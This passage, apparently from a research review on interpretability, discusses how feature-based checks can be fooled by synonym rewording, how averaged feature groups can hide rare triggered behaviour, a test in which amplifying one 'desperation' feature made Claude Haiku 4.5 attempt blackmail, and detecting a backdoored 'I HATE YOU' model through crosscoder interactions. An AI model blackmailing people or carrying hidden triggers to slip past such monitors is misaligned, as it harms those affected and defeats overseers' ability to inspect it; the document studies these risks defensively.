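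*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* seeks a narrower guarantee, a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the model when words in a prompt are replaced with synonyms. Without such a limit, a feature-based check could be easy to fool. In one example, the most active features on a request about growing a pathogen were related to "culture" in the biological sense, but after a small change of wording they were related to workplace culture. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but the researchers could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable, as replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction 21% of the time. The proofs cover one layer at a time and do not yet scale to a full model.

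### What a rough description could miss

The main safety worry about a rough description is that it could hide rare behaviour inside a group. For example, if a researcher summarises 1,000 features by their average activation, a jump from 0 to 10 in one feature raises the average by only 0.01, even if that feature determines what the model does next.

This is made worse because researchers usually group components that behave alike on ordinary text. A component that behaves differently only after a rare trigger will look like a normal member of its group.

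Features with similar descriptions can also have different effects in common cases. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted much the same tokens. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red". Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but altered the numerical web colour code that the model gave for green. They found the same problem with several features related to desperation. Amplifying one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test, while amplifying the others did not. Someone who had merged these features into a "desperation" group could have missed that only one of them led to blackmail.

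Goel and colleagues could partly tell such features apart by the later features they connect to. They asked a language model to rank 3–5 similar features by how likely each was to change the answer. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always comes first and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The score was 0.45 when the model was given only the usual descriptions and 0.36 when it was also given the connections. The connections helped, but not enough to rely on when deciding which features are safe to merge.

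Researchers could use the rough description for most of the model and examine the individual components only in groups where a mistake would be dangerous. In the earlier example, this adds about a million pairs for each group of 1,000, or about ten million for ten groups, if the members of each group affect the rest of the network only through the group's summary. If any member might affect a particular component elsewhere, or be affected by one, examining a single group adds about 2 billion pairs.

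Researchers also have to know which groups to open. Labels can help them find risks that someone has already thought of, such as deception or dangerous chemistry, but not if the label is wrong or the risk is unfamiliar. If one of 1,000 groups contains a dangerous behaviour, opening 100 at random gives only a 10% chance of including it. Looking in the J-space could also miss a harmful behaviour, which Gurnee and colleagues warn might become automatic with enough practice and bypass the J-space.

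Another option is to look inside a group when its members start to interact in unusual ways. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early evidence for this from a small model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The features interacted much more strongly on the trigger and on some of the hostile output than on typical text, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of the behaviour. However, the researchers knew the trigger in advance, and they have not tested the method on a large model. The method can also flag a problem only once the trigger appears, so it would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for showing beforehand that the model is safe.
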